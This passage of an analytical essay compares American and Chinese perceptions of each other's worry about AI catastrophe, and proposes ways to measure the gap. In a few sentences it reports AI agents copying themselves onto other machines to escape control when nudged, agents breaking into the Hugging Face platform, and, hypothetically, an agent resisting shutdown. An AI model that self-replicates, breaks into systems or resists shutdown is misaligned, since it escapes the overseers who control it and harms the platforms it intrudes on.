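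Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, wrote that Western commentators often tell her, mistakenly, that American researchers want to protect humanity while China cares only about protecting the Communist Party. She added that people use this claim to obstruct new safeguards in the United States. Her column, *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* ("What the West has not understood about AI safety in China"), ran in Arabic in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan in November 2026.

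Chan is describing Americans who fear AI and expect Beijing to fear it too, while Sacks is describing a different group that includes opponents of regulation, for whom an indifferent China is a convenient reason to do nothing. We would see this pattern if people assumed that China shared their own attitude to AI risk. The forecasting tournament found something similar, as strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other people were.

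If a survey pooled the two groups, the average guess could be accurate even if every respondent was wrong, because their errors would cancel out.

Neither writer offers figures. Chan names no safety expert who makes the assumption, and Sacks relies on what commentators tell her. Both also use their own knowledge of China as the benchmark, so the "error" is the difference between one American impression and another.

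ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*, a newsletter article, attributes the lack of visible concern about AI risk in China to a lack of money. The writer, who used to live in Beijing, rejects both the claim that China is intrinsically less concerned and the claim, usually heard after a speech by Xi, that it has been won over to safety. Western philanthropists spend an estimated $250–600 million a year on AI safety, while independent safety work in China has almost no funding, so a Chinese graduate who worries about AI is still expected to find an ordinary job. If this explanation is right, an American who judged Chinese concern by counting full-time safety researchers would underestimate it.

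Many Americans make claims about what China will do without addressing whether its officials are worried. For *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson consulted a dozen specialists because he kept hearing the same argument: America can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. People in the AI industry would tell him that they were no experts on China, then base their strategy on the claim that China won't slow down. That claim could be true even if every official in Beijing were terrified, as in the restraint game, where a worried side still races if it expects its rival to.

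Conduct is no safer as evidence that a country is not racing. In *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Brian Tse of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, the host of The Cognitive Revolution pointed out that China had declined to buy Nvidia's H20 chips when the US allowed it to. He reasoned that a country racing regardless of the consequences would buy every chip it could get. But a country might also turn the chips down to build its own chip industry and race better later.

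### Which Chinese people, and which danger

Will Knight, a correspondent for WIRED, visited China in June 2026 and wrote an article headlined "I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too". On the magazine's podcast, he said that safety was a major theme at a Beijing conference and came up often at laboratories and companies. People there seemed to share Americans' worries about hackers misusing AI and about systems getting out of control. A professor at Fudan University in Shanghai was studying whether AI agents would copy themselves onto other machines to escape control, and had found that they would with a little nudging.

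The headline suggests more fear of catastrophe than Knight described. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) quoted an MIT scientist from Knight's article, who said that AI "doesn't need a Chernobyl moment". When the podcast's presenter asked what that might be, Knight suggested a financial crash or a hacking spree that caused an international incident, and said that this, more than AI taking over, seemed to him to be the concern. Either event would be serious, but neither amounts to mass death or a permanent loss of human control.

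Reporters who spoke to Chinese companies heard much less worry. In September, the Financial Times interviewed executives and investors at leading Chinese AI groups for an article that Al Bayan also ran in Arabic. Olcott, Leahy and colleagues (2026), in *لماذا تختلف أمريكا والصين حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* ("Why do America and China differ on AI risks?"), report that the interviewees described no serious internal discussion of catastrophic risk. An investor in two language model developers said that safety hardly ever came up at investor meetings, though researchers had recently begun to discuss it among themselves.

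Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that engineers at top Chinese laboratories said an existential threat seemed distant because their models trailed American ones by months or more. In the same article, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things.

People inside a company may also say little about catastrophe risk because they expect others to deal with it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories expect to piggyback on American work on alignment and security. One Chinese executive told the Financial Times that whoever builds AGI first will have to answer the ethical questions, and that Chinese developers generally assume this will be an American company. Such an executive might never raise the risk at work yet give the same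 probability of catastrophe by 2100 as an American counterpart, so a survey would have to ask for that probability.

Chinese regulators warned in the 2025 edition of their AI safety framework, quoted by Mint, that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence and end up "competing with humanity for control". Sacks describes a September 2026 report connected to the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, that covers catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence and calls for testing before release. But a person familiar with the regulators' thinking told the Financial Times that strict controls would not serve China while it was still catching up.

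Observers disagree even about what one senior official fears. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI risk. Thorbecke's opinion column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* noted that the essay does not mention human extinction and that its main concern is social stability, followed by cyberthreats. Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, read it as touching on some existential risks and indirectly accusing American laboratories of hypocrisy. A source close to Chinese regulators told the Financial Times that the ministry's warning was a signal that there was room to talk about AI at the coming summit.

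The accounts fit together better once they are sorted by group.

| Group in China | Reported concern about loss of control | Other preoccupations |
|---|---|---|
| **Researchers interested in safety** | Present, and similar to American concern (WIRED) | Hacking, unreliable agents, market crashes |
| **Company engineers, executives and investors** | Distant or rarely discussed (Mint; Olcott and colleagues) | Catching up, making money |
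| **Regulators** | Written into frameworks and reports (Mint; Sacks) | Political content, cyberattacks, harm to chatbot users |
| **Minister of state security** | Disputed (Thorbecke; Trivium China) | Social stability, influence operations |

Chan and Sacks could both be right, because people in the first row worry more than those in the second. An American safety researcher who mainly meets people from the first row will overestimate the second row's worry if she assumes that "China" shares her fears. If a commentator reads only the minister's essay and concludes that China worries only about the Party, he will underestimate how worried the first row is.

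Chan and Sacks agree on more than their headlines suggest. Chan reports limited signs that Beijing is taking large-scale threats more seriously, including a Cyberspace Administration official's warning of "extreme loss of control" after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Sacks says that Party control and censorship are central to Chinese regulation. They still disagree about how much weight officials give to loss of control compared with their other concerns, and interviews cannot settle that without numbers.

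Chinese official views may also be changing. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that after an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view instead of a change in policy. Even so, an American who wrote in September that no authoritative Party publication would use such language was wrong within two months.

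Sheehan told Thompson that the same event can raise different worries in the United States and China because Americans judge each incident by whether it means AGI is close. AGI has always anchored how Americans see AI, he said, whereas China's political leaders come to new evidence without that conclusion in mind. People in San Francisco might therefore see the break-in at Hugging Face as a step towards losing control of AI, while people in Beijing might see it as a cybersecurity failure. An American who knew how widely Chinese state media had covered the break-in could still misjudge what Chinese officials had learned from it.

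### How Chinese observers read American warnings

Much less evidence exists about the other perception gap, between what Chinese experts think Americans believe and what Americans actually believe. Most of this evidence concerns the reaction to Amodei's September essay on pacing the frontier.

Chinese state media treated the essay as insincere. In the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Schaefer and her host said that China Daily had called his proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". The Financial Times reported that an unnamed expert in the Global Times, another state outlet, had also called his motives mainly commercial. Taken literally, these articles imply that one of the American business leaders most outspoken about his worries has little or no real fear. But editors who wanted to reject a slowdown had reason to question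 his sincerity whether or not they believed he was sincere.

Some engineers seem to hold a similar view without prompting. In *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* ("China has no time for AI panic"), Lin (2026) reports that Chinese developers dismiss the American alarm as hypocrisy and treat fear of losing control as a purely American problem. In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), published by The Straits Times, the New York Times correspondent Lily Kuo imagined that Beijing would respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and rounding up those responsible.

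ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes the reaction to a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liu wrote that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and compared the prospect to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Commenters overwhelmingly supported him, and some dismissed Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's talk of major risks as alarmism. ChinaTalk's writer thinks the engineers in closest contact with American AI researchers are starting to conclude that those researchers are driven only by hostility to China.

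If that is right, more contact has not made beliefs more accurate. But people who comment on a viral post are a poor sample of engineers.

Liu, who works at DeepSeek, expects AI to take over the work he has spent years mastering, and he fears a future in which a few companies control most resources. He keeps working because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped: "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." Thompson's American acquaintances reason in almost the same way. An American who knew only that Liu works hard at DeepSeek would probably guess that he wasn't worried about AI.

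Other Chinese experts believe that American fears are real but object to the policies proposed alongside them. Amodei wanted any slowdown to preserve the American lead, through limits on China's access to advanced chips and action against *distillation*, in which a company trains its model on the output of a rival's model. Xiao Qian, a vice-dean of Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, told the Financial Times that Chinese safety experts wanted to work with the United States, but that the essay had disappointed them because it suggested less room for cooperation than they had expected.

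Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, said that attributing Chinese progress to distillation creates security fears and political pressure that hinder cooperation.

Schaefer makes the same distinction from the American side. She thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. A survey question such as "How worried are American company leaders about AI?" would miss this distinction. Xiao might accurately rate their worry as high, while an engineer who thinks the warnings are a sales pitch might rate it as low, and both might oppose the same agreement. The survey should therefore have separate questions on how worried the Americans are and whether they would keep an agreement.

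### Who comes to unofficial talks

A *Track II dialogue* is an unofficial meeting of experts and former officials from two countries. Participants can speak more freely because they cannot commit their governments to anything. Chinese think tanks and technology companies held several of these dialogues with American counterparts before the September 2026 summit, and some staff of leading AI companies took part. Participants told the Financial Times that both sides feared very powerful AI systems getting out of control, but that rivalry between their governments made it harder to agree on safeguards.

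Unofficial dialogues are the best evidence that some Americans and some Chinese people share a fear of AI catastrophe and know that they share it. They are weak evidence of how many do, because the people who attend are not a representative sample.

Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), three American researchers who went to China in spring 2026, say in *Ahead of Beijing* that they went to make the American case on loss of control. They also listened to their hosts, but people who travel to China to warn about a danger are more worried about it than most Americans, and those who agree to receive them are probably more interested in it than most people in China. At the end of April, two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi (the Yi Zeng of MIRI's memo), joined a discussion of AI risk that Senator Bernie Sanders had convened on Capitol Hill. Pekingnology, a newsletter on China, lists Max Tegmark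 and David Krueger, both well known for their warnings about AI, among the other speakers.

The distortion can be large. If 20% of Chinese AI experts are seriously worried, and worried experts are eight times as likely as others to end up at the table, their share of the Chinese delegation will be:

(0.2 × 8) / (0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1) = 67%

An American who assumed the Chinese delegation was typical would overestimate Chinese concern by 47 points. The Chinese delegates would likewise overestimate American concern, and both groups would leave more confident in their mistaken impressions.

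China's official counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, probably narrows the circle of people visitors meet even further. ChinaTalk describes the association, launched in February 2025, as a network of people already employed at Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the state think tank CAICT and other bodies, with no budget or staff of its own. Zhou Bowen runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and also chairs the working group that writes China's AI safety standards. A visitor could therefore meet the same person in several roles and count one opinion more than once.

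On the other hand, these people may be more useful to a negotiator than a random sample. An official deciding whether an agreement is feasible needs to know what the person drafting the standards thinks, and can learn that in an afternoon. But the official can't treat that person's answer as a measurement of Chinese opinion.

Company visits are subject to a different bias. In China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, a writer who toured DeepSeek, Moonshot and other firms with a group of British and American AI specialists cautions that the hosts were doing their best to make a favourable impression. A Chinese newspaper quoted one person the group met as calling the visit a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models abroad. Hosts courting foreign customers might play up safety to seem responsible or play it down to seem confident, so even the direction of the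 bias is hard to determine.

Some conversations never happen. A Chinese cybersecurity researcher who had built a test of AI models' hacking abilities told Knight that restrictions on his American colleagues kept them from working with him. Americans therefore know least about the views of the Chinese experts who do the most sensitive work, and those experts may have seen the most to worry about.

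### The official dialogue since October

Officials could in principle replace some of this guesswork by asking each other. In September, the United States and China announced a formal dialogue on AI, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). There was reason to doubt that it would, since China had announced a similar agreement in May and no official talks had followed by mid-September.

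In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said that work on the dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. It also quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

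These accounts overlap only partly, since Bessent described a rule about weapons and Xinhua described a general aim that could cover anything from chatbots to superintelligence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contained the military agreement. The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and jacquesthibs found China's own record of the meeting too short to add much detail. Trump also called the technology "almost completely good" that week. All this provides almost no evidence of how worried each leader thought the other was.

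As of late November, a single English-language search had found no account of a formal session of the dialogue, but a session could have taken place without publicity.

Researchers may eventually learn more from the incident channel than they have from the speeches. To use it, each government has to decide which events are serious enough to report to a rival, and reporting has downsides. If Beijing reported an AI agent that had resisted being shut down, American officials would learn that someone in China considered this dangerous. A lack of reports would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that nothing had happened, that nobody was worried, or that neither side trusted the other with the information.

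### Putting numbers on a meeting

Organizers of unofficial talks could turn them into measurements at little cost. Before the first session, each participant would write down, privately:

1. their own probability that people will permanently lose control of AI by 2100;
2. their guess at the median answer among the other delegation;
3. their guess at the median among AI researchers in the other country as a whole.

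They would answer again at the end, and once more three months later to see whether any change had lasted. The organizers would publish only each delegation's medians and its average guesses.

The last two questions have to be separate because a meeting can improve one guess while spoiling the other. Imagine twelve Americans meeting twelve Chinese experts, with these results:

| Americans' average guess of | Before | After | Measured median | Gap before | Gap after |
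|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The Chinese delegation's median** | 3% | 9% | 10% | −7 | −1 |
| **The median for Chinese AI researchers** | 3% | 8% | 4% | −1 | +4 |

The Americans learned a lot about the delegation they met, but they generalized from it to the whole country and left with a less accurate view of the country than they had before the meeting. If participants had been asked only about the delegation, the meeting would have looked like a complete success.

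Even twelve people can be enough to detect a change of this size, because each person is compared with themselves. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 4 points, the average change has a margin of error of about plus or minus 2.5 points. The second row also needs a survey of Chinese researchers as its benchmark, and that survey doesn't exist yet. Until it does, the organizers could check only the guesses about the delegations.

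News can also change estimates. An AI accident during the week of the meeting might raise everyone's guesses regardless of what the delegates said to each other. Organizers could control for this by inviting twice as many people as they have room for, choosing at random who attends the first round, and asking those waiting for the next round to answer on the same dates. Delegates may also change their own minds while they talk, so organizers should compare each side's final guesses with the other side's final answers.

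Interviewers could use the same method in conversations they already hold. Thompson's specialists told him that Chinese laboratories were getting serious about AGI and that Americans had absorbed too much science fiction. He could have ended each interview by asking what share of senior staff at Chinese AI companies would put the chance of losing control of AI at 5% or more, and what American safety researchers would guess that share to be. If Chan answered 20% and 60%, and Sacks answered 25% and 50%, the dispute over the direction of the error would mostly reflect which Americans each had been listening to.
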